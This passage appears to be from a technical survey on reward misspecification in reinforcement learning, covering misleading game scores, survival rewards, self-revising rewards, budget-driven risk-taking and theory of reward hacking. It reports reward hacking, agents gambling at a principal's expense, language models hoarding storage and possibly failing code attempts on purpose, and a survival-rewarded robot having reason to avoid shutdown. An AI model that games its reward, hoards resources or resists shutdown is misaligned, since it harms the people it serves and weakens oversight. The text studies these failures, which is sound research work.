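Some researchers now measure progress separately from score. *BALROG* (2024) introduced a measure based on how often human players go on to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. It uses the higher of the two values, so an agent can still advance on this measure by camping if it gains enough experience. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports this measure alongside the score but still uses changes in score as the reward. Scores can also be misleading in text adventures. *TextQuests*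 (2025) found that a player can often complete a game without getting the maximum score.

### Scoreboard traps

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured how often a score is misleading. They call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. Positions a and b form a trap when

score(a) > score(b) and Y(a) < Y(b)

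where Y is the average final outcome when play continues from that position.

Liu and colleagues run most of their experiments in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and negotiate or fight with one another. The score includes citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. To estimate Y, they save a game and have Freeciv's built-in computer players finish it eight times, with different random events each time. Y is the player's average final score.

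Each comparison is between two positions from different games, at most ten turns apart. A pair counts as decidable only if the difference in Y is more than twice its standard error, which excludes most differences due to luck in the replays.

In one pair of 120-turn games, game A had the higher score until turn 50. However, replays started from some of those turns ended with higher scores in game B than in game A.

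Such a pair could arise when one player invests in a new city. Founding a city requires Settlers, which use up two citizens in Freeciv's main ruleset. In an invented example, both players have 20 points, and B then builds Settlers and drops to 18. Across replays, A averages a final score of 60 and B averages 70. If the standard error of the difference is 3 points, the 10-point gap is large enough to count, so the pair is a trap.

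If the agent were rewarded for each change in score, Settlers would still be a good choice for a perfect planner. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so B would still earn more reward. However, the temporary loss could mislead a short-sighted learner.

### How often scores mislead

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement in seven other games, using replays by game-playing programs suited to each.

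| Game | Visible score | Decidable pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to finish | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of remaining pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the other players | 18% |
| Freeciv, main ruleset | Game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go, small board | Area controlled | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

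In Othello, picking the position with the smaller disc lead would be right more often than picking the one with the larger lead. In Freeciv, traps are most common early on. They make up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of a game but only 8% in the final tenth, when an investment has little time left to produce benefits.

Some of these traps could reflect differences between maps, since one player may have started in a better place. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared, at the same turn, pairs of their own agents' games that began from the same start. Between turns 30 and 69, 18 to 22% of these pairs were traps, so map differences cannot explain the whole effect.

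They also found that the score was less informative in longer games. Its correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, while the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because it rests on ten games of each length, and the main set of 120-turn games had a trap rate of only 26%.

### Can a language model spot a trap?

Liu and colleagues showed pairs of Freeciv positions to five leading language models, including GPT-6 Astra, and asked which would turn out better. The models chose correctly in only 26 to 34% of trap pairs, compared with 77 to 82% of the other pairs they were tested on. Warning the models that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to between 32 and 38%, still worse than guessing.

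By definition, the score is wrong on trap pairs, so a model that relies on it will do badly on them. But the models would also do badly on an ordinary mixture of pairs. If 26% of pairs were traps, their overall accuracy would be about 65 to 69%, compared with 74% for always choosing the higher score.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge to make the comparison, using 10,800 pairs labelled with the final scores of replays or of games the agent had played. In games it had not seen, the judge was right on 77.5% of trap pairs and 88% of other pairs. On the same mixture, it would be right about 85% of the time.

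The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its training labels. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained on actual outcomes was right on 61% of trap pairs, while one trained on another language model's labels for the same pairs was right on 39%, because it had learned that model's mistakes. The full judge's accuracy on traps fell to 11% when it was given only the scores and not the rest of the position, and to 59% under an older Freeciv ruleset that it had not trained on.

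### From comparisons to rewards

Comparing two positions shows which is better but not by how much, and the learning algorithm needs a number. To produce that number, Liu and colleagues have the judge compare the current position with four reference positions that come from a similar point in the game and have known final scores. The judge's average probability of preferring the current position determines where that position falls on the scale of those scores.

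Suppose the reference positions ended with 7, 15, 25 and 33 points. If the judge prefers the current position with an average probability of one half, its estimated value is 20, midway between the two middle scores. If the agent's next decision raises that probability to two thirds, the value becomes 25 and the agent gets credit for a 5-point improvement, even if its current score fell.

The algorithm credits the decision at step t with

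Aₜ = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ[Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ[R − Φ(s_T)]

where Φ is the estimated value of a position, T is the last step and R is the actual final score. The sum runs over the later steps k, starting at t. The last term corrects the judge if its final estimate was wrong.

Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.9, so a change in value 20 decisions later counts about 12% as much as an immediate one. The agent can still learn to invest because the judge's value for the current position includes the expected later benefit. If the judge undervalues a good investment, the agent receives little credit for making it.

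### Training a Freeciv player

Liu and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to play 120-turn games with three rewards. The first was the final score alone, the second was based on the current score and the third on the judge's estimates. Training began with positions 20 turns from the end and moved back to 40, 80 and then all 120 turns. The table gives the average improvement in final score during each phase, over three runs per reward.

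| Turns left | Final score only | Current score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

The judge helped most with 80 turns left, when traps were common and it could already tell good positions from bad ones. Its gain of 8.94 points was 77% larger than the gain from rewarding only the final score.

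In full games, the judge did poorly because it could hardly rank early positions. Between turns 10 and 29, the rank correlation between its estimates and the final scores was about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. Liu and colleagues therefore made a hybrid reward that switches gradually from the current score to the judge around turn 35. The judge has 12% of the weight at turn 25 and 88% at turn 45. This hybrid gained 5.21 points, and another that began with the final-score reward gained 5.15, compared with 2.77 for the judge alone. The comparison is fair because all three groups of agents started the last phase from the same trained models.

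The comparison between the three original rewards is less fair. Each agent started a phase with what it had learned in the previous one, so a large gain can partly reflect a poor start. From positions with 80 turns left, the untrained model scored 40.7, and the nine agents trained with a single reward scored between 52.4 and 60.2 at the end of the phase. A judge-trained agent had the lowest of these nine scores, and it was apparently also the agent that had gained the most, at 11.6 points. If so, it started the phase playing no better than the untrained model.

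The final results were also much closer than the gains. In full games, the better hybrid scored 23.35, compared with 23.29 for agents trained on the current score and 23.21 for those trained only on the final score. Agents trained with the judge alone scored 21.30 and were eliminated in 9.7% of games, more than twice as often as agents trained with either of the simpler rewards. All of them far outperformed the untrained model, which scored 7.38. The judge clearly learned to recognise many traps from replays, but the evidence that this produced a better player is weak.

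Another reason for caution is that the current score ranked the agents' own positions better than the judge did at every stage of the game. Between turns 50 and 69, for example, the score's rank correlation with the final score was 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge. The judge can still add information when the score is wrong, but an agent's reward also has to work when the score is right.

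### What replay could measure in a survival world

Replay corrects a misleading current score only if the final outcome measures what the designer wants. Liu and colleagues use Freeciv's final score, which is itself a proxy. In NetHack, judging replays by final score could again favor camping.

The result also depends on the skill of whoever plays the replays. If a weak agent takes over a NetHack character on level 10, it will probably die soon, and the replay will make descending look like a mistake, even though a skilled player might win from the same position.

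A scoreboard trap can occur without depletion, as with building Settlers, but depletion can also create one. After 100 steps in Payne's pasture, a greedy forager has about 400 units of energy and a moderate one has about 50. The greedy forager therefore has the higher reward at that point, but it later starves while the moderate one survives.

An experimenter could find the point of no return by saving the greedy forager's pasture at every step and replaying from each save with a more careful forager. As calculated earlier, the last chance comes around step 109 for a forager that can stop gathering completely, but around step 103 for one that can only switch to the moderate action. If a replay from step 106 fails, the reason may just be that the replacement forager couldn't stop completely.

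An experimenter could use replays to measure how much an agent loses by leaving an apple unpicked in a shared orchard. The experimenter would restore the same orchard many times, make one agent leave an apple in half of the replays, and record who collects the extra apples that grow. If other agents took nearly all of them, a longer horizon would give the first agent little reason to leave the apple.

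The replays would have to run long enough for the harm to appear. In the pasture, a 200-step replay starting at step 100 would end with the greedy forager alive and still holding far more energy. Also recording the remaining stock would reveal the problem much sooner, because the greedy forager's pasture is empty by about step 139.

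## Rewarding survival itself, and rewards that change during life

Points, stored energy and game scores can all mislead an agent. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) criticised almost all earlier research on survival agents for using hand-made rewards that did not guarantee survival. A designer might instead reward the agent only for staying alive, but this reward also has problems.

### What a survival reward costs

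A reward of one point for each step alive would barely discourage greedy foraging in Payne's pasture. With γ = 0.99, the greedy forager earns a discounted return of 98.2 over its life, compared with 100 for a forager that lives forever. A forager that learns without resets also finds out about starvation only by dying, when it is too late to change its behavior.

A survival reward also credits everything the agent did during a long life, including its mistakes. In their Eden experiments, Chen and colleagues call a life "deceptive" if it lasts a long time even though some of the agent's decisions were unreasonable. Large reserves of food and water make such lives more likely because the agent can make mistakes without dying. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why agents with larger reserves lived longer on average, but their performance was sometimes unstable.

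The agent may also come to value survival more than its task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a simulated walker that earned a bonus for each step on which it had not fallen, along with rewards for other parts of the task. The researchers trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested it without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best. A basic walking gait was too hard for the algorithm to discover without a bonus, while too large a bonus led it to exploit the bonus and neglect the other rewards. Similarly, a harvesting robot rewarded only for staying in operation would have no reason to deliver fruit and some reason to avoid being switched off.

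### Creatures that revise their own rewards

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) gives simulated creatures frequent rewards that can change over the generations. Bailey considered rewarding them for each surviving offspring, but a creature would have to do several things correctly before it received any reward, and someone would still have to choose that reward.

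The creatures, called Ents, eat plants that grow in the light and spread by seed. Ents use energy to move, grow and even rest, and an Ent starves if it loses too much of its body mass. It can live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time. An Ent with enough mass and energy can become a mother, and it produces offspring when another Ent touches it. All the Ents share one policy, which PPO trains on their combined experience.

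Each Ent's reward at a given step is

R = θ_food f + θ_birth b + θ_pain p + Σ θⱼ ΔCⱼ

In this formula, f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced, and p is pain, which comes from injuries, bites and dying early. ΔCⱼ is the change in the Ent's holdings of each of four goods, one of which is coins. The weights θ start at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain and 0.3 for coins. Coins have no use, and collecting them takes time and energy.

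Bailey's method is called RULE, short for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. Each Ent inherits its mother's weights, along with an expectation Eᵢ(τ) of how much reward it should have received from component i by age τ. When it becomes a mother itself, the algorithm compares this expectation with Aᵢ, the amount it has actually received, and makes two changes:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + βᵢ sign(Aᵢ − Eᵢ(τ))

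Eᵢ(τ) ← Eᵢ(τ) + αᵢ sign(Aᵢ − Eᵢ(τ))

The step sizes αᵢ and βᵢ are fixed, and the pain weight never changes. For coins, βᵢ is about 0.011. Suppose a mother expected 3 points from coins by her age but received only 2. Her offspring's coin weight would be 0.289 instead of 0.3. If she had received 4 points, it would be 0.311.

This rule alone doesn't favour either change. The coin weight falls only if Ents that collect fewer coins have more offspring, because most updates are then downward. All Ents share one policy that doesn't take the weights as input, so an Ent with a low coin weight doesn't behave differently from its neighbours. The new weights affect behaviour by changing the average reward from which the policy learns. Bailey compares this to a majority vote in which only Ents that reproduce can vote.

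### The coins challenge

Bailey first trained the Ents, resetting the world whenever they died out, until they could maintain a population and reliably collected coins. He then stopped the resets and gradually increased the supply of coins from 10 every 10 seconds. The supply reached 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds and kept rising. In an earlier test without learning, populations always collapsed at a constant supply of 50 or more.

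The table gives the percentage of populations that survived. In the conditions with evolution, inherited traits such as body size could also change.

| Condition | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning, fixed rewards | 0% | 0% |
| Learning, fixed rewards and evolution | 0% | 0% |
| Learning with RULE | 80% | 83% |
| Learning with RULE and evolution | 75% | 0% |

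Without evolution, populations that learned with fixed rewards lasted about 60% longer than those that did not learn, but they all died out. With RULE, the average coin weight fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 in the surviving populations. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates for them. Each condition had 10 or 12 runs, so the difference between RULE and fixed rewards is convincing. Bailey suggests that evolution did harm under the faster increase because unfavourable traits shrank the population before RULE could save it.

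Bailey blames the fixed rewards for the collapses, but he says that collecting fewer coins would have earned the Ents more under those same rewards, because they would have lived longer, eaten more and had more offspring. The Ents died out before they discovered this. If he is right, a perfect planner would not have needed different reward weights.

The discount factor may be a large part of the explanation. Bailey used γ = 0.99, and the Ents made 50 decisions per second, so their effective horizon was only about two seconds in a life that could last 200. The 1-point penalty for starving ten seconds later had a discounted value of less than 0.01, while a coin was worth 0.3 immediately. Lowering the coin weight made the immediate reward account for this later harm, so RULE may have compensated for the short horizon. Training fixed-reward Ents with a higher γ would show how much of the problem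 remained.

Bailey also tested coins that directly helped or harmed the Ents. When coins acted as vitamins, providing energy and making reproduction more likely, all 12 populations survived and the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1. When coins were weak poisons, the weight fell to about 0.01 and 75% of populations survived. No population survived strong poisons. But according to the results table, Bailey tested strong poisons only with the faster increase and weak ones only with the slower increase, so it isn't clear how much the strength of the poison mattered.

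RULE could also make a new activity rewarding. In populations that had never seen coins and started with a coin weight near zero, the weight stayed there for ordinary coins but rose to 1 for vitamins.

### What keeps the new rewards on course

Bailey fixed the pain weight at −1 so that the other weights could be compared with it. He also chose what could earn a reward and set upper and lower limits for the weights. Within those limits, the weights depend on which Ents have offspring and what those Ents have experienced.

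This could take them far from a designer's aims. If the coins had been litter that the designer wanted the Ents to collect, RULE would have cut the reward for collecting them by about 90%, and the population would have survived by mostly leaving the litter alone. Bailey counts the same change as a success because he wanted the population to survive.

A population can also become dependent on conditions that may not last. As the Ents came to rely on vitamins, their average food weight fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones. Raising the weight from 0.04 back to 0.3 would take 28 upward updates at RULE's step size. If the vitamins suddenly stopped, the Ents might starve before the weight recovered, though Bailey did not test this.

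A designer might not be able to detect such drift by inspecting the weights. Bailey gives the example of a population whose food weight rises to its maximum. Eating more might help the population by driving out a competitor for space, but a designer who saw only the weight could conclude that food itself mattered most.

RULE could also create a feedback loop, because an activity that earns more than expected gets a higher weight, which encourages more of it. Bailey looked for this in a stable environment with both RULE and evolution switched on and found no systematic increase in the weights. He thinks the demands of survival may limit this kind of reward hacking but leaves open whether it would appear in a more complex world.

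Overharvesting would be a harder test than coins. An Ent that wastes time on coins is likely to have fewer offspring, so the harm is visible while some of the population is still doing well. In Payne's pasture, taking more food benefits a forager until the food runs out. If extra energy led to more offspring, RULE would keep raising the reward for food just when the foragers needed to eat less. Bailey's experiments do not show whether RULE could prevent this kind of collapse.

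### Taking risks when the budget is low

Even with a fixed reward, the need to survive can change which risks an agent takes. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent whose rewards are added to a budget b and whose losses are subtracted from it. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It therefore can't lose more than it has, and a reward of R is worth

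R̃ = max(−b, R)

The value of an action a is then

Q(b, a) = E[R̃] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) V(b′)

where E means the average, V(b′) is the value of continuing with a new budget b′, and the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first term can favour risk, because it ignores any loss beyond the current budget. The second favours caution, because an agent that runs out of budget gets no future rewards.

In one of their examples, the agent has a budget of $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The safe coin always pays $1. The risky coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff would normally be zero. But the agent can lose only the $1 it has, which raises the average to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50. With one round left, it should choose the risky coin.

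When more rounds remain, an agent that goes broke also loses what it could have won in them. The table gives the agent's average final budget if it makes the best choices after the first round.

| Rounds left | Safe coin first | Risky coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this result. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long time left, it can prefer the action most likely to let it survive, even if it earns less. With a small budget near the end, it can prefer to gamble.

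These preferences can conflict with those of the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Suppose the principal has to pay the agent's losses in full. Over three rounds, always choosing the safe coin would earn the principal $3. But an agent that understands the odds does best for its own budget by choosing the risky coin until it has won twice, and only then the safe one. This plan earns the principal an average of $0.25.

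A larger penalty would not help, because an agent with only $1 loses $1 whether the risky coin is set to cost it $10 or $1,000. The principal could instead add a bonus to the safe coin. In the final round, this bonus would have to exceed $3.50. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a large enough bonus can always work if the agent has an alternative that shares no possible outcomes with the harmful action. Without such an alternative, they can't guarantee a solution.

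The principal and the agent may also have different horizons. A principal who cares about ten rounds would want the agent to start with the safe coin, even if the principal's losses were capped too, but an agent that plans only three rounds ahead would start with the risky one.

The same problem can arise in harvesting. A forager about to starve loses little reward by eating the last of a resource, because any damage after its death doesn't affect its reward. The designer, or the foragers that outlive it, are then left without the resource.

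Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so a trained agent may behave differently. They also gave the coin game to five language models, all of them old by late 2026. With three rounds and plenty of time to reason, the three reasoning models chose the risky coin first, while the other two chose the safe one. With ten rounds, all five chose the safe coin. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models switched to the safe coin in the three-round game. The test was informal, and the prompt told the models to maximise their expected returns. It shows that some models could find the incentive to gamble, but not that they would gamble at a principal's expense.

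### Does selection by survival prevent reward hacking?

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) claims that its training method makes "proxy optimisation impossible". A language model acts in a simulated computing environment with limited storage. The researchers keep the attempts that increase the model's available storage and train the next version on them.

They argue that storage is more than a score, because a system could use it to keep copies of itself or its training data. A strategy that exploited the reward without helping the system persist would use up the resource the system needed and so eventually eliminate itself.

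But the method selects for a measured gain in storage, and the prompt gives the model the goal of freeing up space. Storage is therefore a proxy for survival, as energy was for Payne's foragers. It has the same weakness, because the method keeps counting gains after the system has all the space it needs for its copies. A system can do well by hoarding storage, even if this adds nothing to its chances of survival.

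The models' survival wasn't really at stake in the experiment either. When a model had taken all the available space or made the environment unusable, it got a new environment. It did not have to live with the damage, which removes the main reason to expect destructive strategies to eliminate themselves. Unsuccessful models also had successors. In one line of models, the share of total space freed fell from 13.9% to 6.2%, and the researchers still trained another version, which freed 4.5%.

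Dodgson and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a strategy that works only briefly from one that will keep working, because it uses only the immediate gain.

They attribute that line's failure to its training data, which came from the three earlier rounds with the best results. Another line used only the three most recent rounds and kept improving. This would fit the idea that peak scores are a poor guide to lasting success, but the evidence is weak because there was only one line of each kind, and the two differed greatly before their training methods diverged. By the fifth version, the line that later collapsed was freeing 13.2% of the space, compared with 6.7% for the line that kept improving.

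Most later versions of the models also developed an unintended habit: their first attempts at writing code rarely or never worked, even though more of their code ran successfully overall. Dodgson and colleagues believe the models had learned to fail on purpose to get information from the error messages. A simpler explanation is that the method gave equal credit to every step of a successful run, including the failed attempts. Runs with more corrections also produced more training examples, so the next version may just have copied the failures. Removing failed attempts from the training data would help show which explanation is right.

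Selection for actual survival could still reward behaviour that exploits a flaw in the environment. In an early version of Bailey's simulation, a mistake made movement add energy instead of using it up, so the Ents learned to run backwards in tight circles instead of eating. Since energy kept them alive, selecting the survivors would have favoured this behaviour too.

Even perfect selection for survival would leave a gap between the reward and the true objective, unless the designer wanted survival above all else. If the designer wanted a useful computer system, selection would still keep a version that survived by holding on to storage its users needed, even though that version failed at its job.

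## Depletion and the theory of reward misspecification

A reward can differ from the designer's true objective in several ways, and different mismatches need different remedies. Pan and colleagues sort them into three types:

- Wrong weights: the reward counts the right things but gives some of them too much or too little importance. A reward for traffic control might penalise hard acceleration too lightly compared with delays.
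- Wrong concept: the reward uses a different quantity to represent what the designer wants, such as the average speed of cars instead of their commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right quantity, but only in some places or for some of the time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

A harvest reward that ignores the future stock covers too short a period. If the designer wants fish for decades but the episode ends after ten years, the reward measures the right quantity but leaves out the later harvests. In Payne's pasture, the greedy forager has the higher total reward after 500 steps, but the moderate forager has overtaken it by step 1,000. A longer episode would correct that error.

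Lengthening the episode would not correct every harvesting reward. If the designer wants a forest for birds to live in, a point per felled tree rewards the wrong concept however long the episode lasts. A penalty for exceeding a wood limit has the wrong weight if it is so small that the agent still gains reward by exceeding the limit.

### Nine flawed rewards

In Pan and colleagues' four simulations, the agent drove a few cars among simulated human drivers, set the level of social distancing in an epidemic, dosed insulin for a patient with diabetes, or flew the plane in Riverraid. The table shows the results for their nine misspecified rewards.

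| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weights | No |
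| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting penalised | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The agents were neural networks of varying capability, with sizes that differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but in five cases they earned less true reward. In the traffic simulation that rewarded speed, small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway stayed clear, but the passengers on the ramp never got onto it. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this failure.

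The count of five depends on how one measures capability. Larger networks did no harm with the Riverraid reward that undervalued smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. The insulin case also depends on an unusual true objective, the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. Larger networks kept the patient healthier but used more insulin. Only one of the nine rewards had the wrong scope, and the error was in space rather than time, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often short episodes cause depletion.

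In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused three of these simulations. They started from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and trained agents on a flawed reward. Their insulin task roughly reverses the earlier one, since the true objective is health and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher (less negative) values are better.

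| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with states and actions kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

This confirms that optimising such proxies can do a lot of damage. It doesn't test the sudden drops, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared training methods, not networks of different sizes.

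### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

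A proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable if the agent has few options. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth one point to the robot's owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never raise it by leaving the house dirtier. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

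But their main theorem rules this out once the agent may also act at random. Over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

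Payne's pasture can illustrate both results. These numbers follow from its rules:

| Policy | Food gathered in 300 steps | Food gathered in 1,000 steps | Steps survived out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 695 | 695 | 398 |
| Moderate | 550 | 1,950 | 1,000 |

If the true objective is survival, food gathered in 300 steps is a hackable proxy, because the greedy policy gathers more and dies sooner. Food gathered in 1,000 steps is unhackable for these two policies. It stays unhackable if we add a patient policy that is moderate for 280 steps and then greedy. The patient policy gathers about 4,110 units and also survives.

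The longer proxy also becomes hackable if we add a policy that flips a coin at the start and is either greedy or patient from then on. On average, this policy gathers about 2,400 units, more than the moderate policy, but survives only about 700 steps.

An agent trained on the longer proxy would have no reason to settle on the coin flip, because the patient policy gathers more. The theorem therefore means that the designer has no guarantee, but it doesn't imply that anything will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that policy.

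Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if an agent optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. If the moderate forager is the base policy, a forager that learned to be greedy would count as hacking if the proxy met the correlation requirement, but the patient forager would not.

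Their definition leads to a guarantee. If ρ is the correlation, P is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T is the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations, then

T ≥ (1/ρ)[P − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the states the agent visits, and its actions in them, have moved from those of the base policy. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so the true reward is guaranteed to improve if the proxy improves by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Training can therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base policy.

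Whether the penalty compares states or only actions matters a great deal for a harvester. In the logistic fishery from earlier, a stock of 50 fish grows by 1.25 per step. An agent that catches 1.30 per step takes only 4% more than the sustainable amount but empties the fishery in about 275 steps. The penalty would be tiny if it compared only actions, but large if it compared states, because the base policy keeps the stock at 50 fish. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect with insulin, where slightly smaller doses led to very different glucose levels, and keeping the actions close to the base policy's did not improve on that policy.

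The method still has two problems with depletion. Its measure discounts future visits, so at γ = 0.99 everything after step 275 gets only about 6% of the total weight. The method also needs a base policy that keeps the stock healthy, and imitating a fleet that already overfishes would not provide one. The results in the table are somewhat better than a designer should expect, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers usually can't measure true reward.

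### Why more optimisation can hurt

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the true reward often rises, peaks and then falls as training increases the proxy reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are coordinates, so each policy is a point, and all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point towards higher proxy reward. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first move raises both. Eventually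 the point reaches a side of the solid and can only slide along it, which may raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

For example, an orchard keeper might have ten hours a day to divide between picking fruit, tending trees and doing nothing. The proxy reward is 2 points per hour of picking and 1 per hour of tending, but the owner values them the other way round.

| Stage of training | Picking | Tending | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
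|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first the keeper spends idle hours picking, which increases both rewards. When the idle hours run out, more picking leaves less time for tending, and the trees' health declines.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random rules. They generated pairs of rewards at random, blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward, and varied how strongly they optimised each proxy. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it does not estimate how often human-written rewards would fail. They also found that short-sighted agents had smaller drops. This may not carry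 over to a fishery, where short-sightedness can cause the collapse.

They propose a rule for stopping training in time. The designer chooses an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. For the orchard keeper, the real angle is 60°, and the gain drops to half its steepest value when the idle hours run out. Half is below sin 60° (0.87), so training stops there, with the true reward at its peak of 12. But a designer who trusted the proxy too much and set θ to 25° would continue training, because half is still above sin 25° (0.42).

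The rule prevented the drop in every experiment when the angle θ was correct. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world, because it guards against a drop for every possible true reward within that angle. To set θ, the designer has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is, which may require expert judgements of the true reward.

Early stopping can help with irreversible depletion if the agent trains in a simulation. The designer can let it deplete the simulated resource as many times as necessary, keep the policy from before the drop, and use that policy in the real environment. If the agent has only one life in which to learn, the resource may be beyond recovery before there is enough experience to calculate the stopping rule. The agent also keeps acting on its learned policy after training stops. In the forest environment that Shah and colleagues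 built, the policy with the highest reward was already cutting down the last trees, so freezing it would have preserved that behavior.

The forest example also shows that this approach can miss depletion. If the designer wanted as many felled trees as possible over the long run, the reward was correct and the angle was zero, so the rule would never have stopped training, even though the agent deforested most of its worlds before it learned restraint.

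### Paying for the means

A farmer stores seed to plant it. The crop is a terminal goal, which the farmer wants for its own sake, and the stored seed is an instrumental goal, which matters because it leads to the crop. If a designer rewards an agent for every day it holds seed, the agent may never plant any.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this mistake in a world with three states. The agent is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

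The best policy always moves on and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy stays in the instrumental state forever and earns −1. Now suppose the proxy is right everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it pays M/20. With M = 100, the averages per step are:

| Reward and value of ε | Always move on | Stay in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, ε = 0.01 | 0.97 | −1 |
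| Proxy, ε = 0.01 | 1.03 | 5 |
| True reward, ε = 0.1 | 8.25 | −1 |
| Proxy, ε = 0.1 | 8.75 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the proxy chooses the worst possible policy when the terminal state is hard to reach again, but the same proxy is harmless when that state is easier to reach. The threshold is ε = 1/19.

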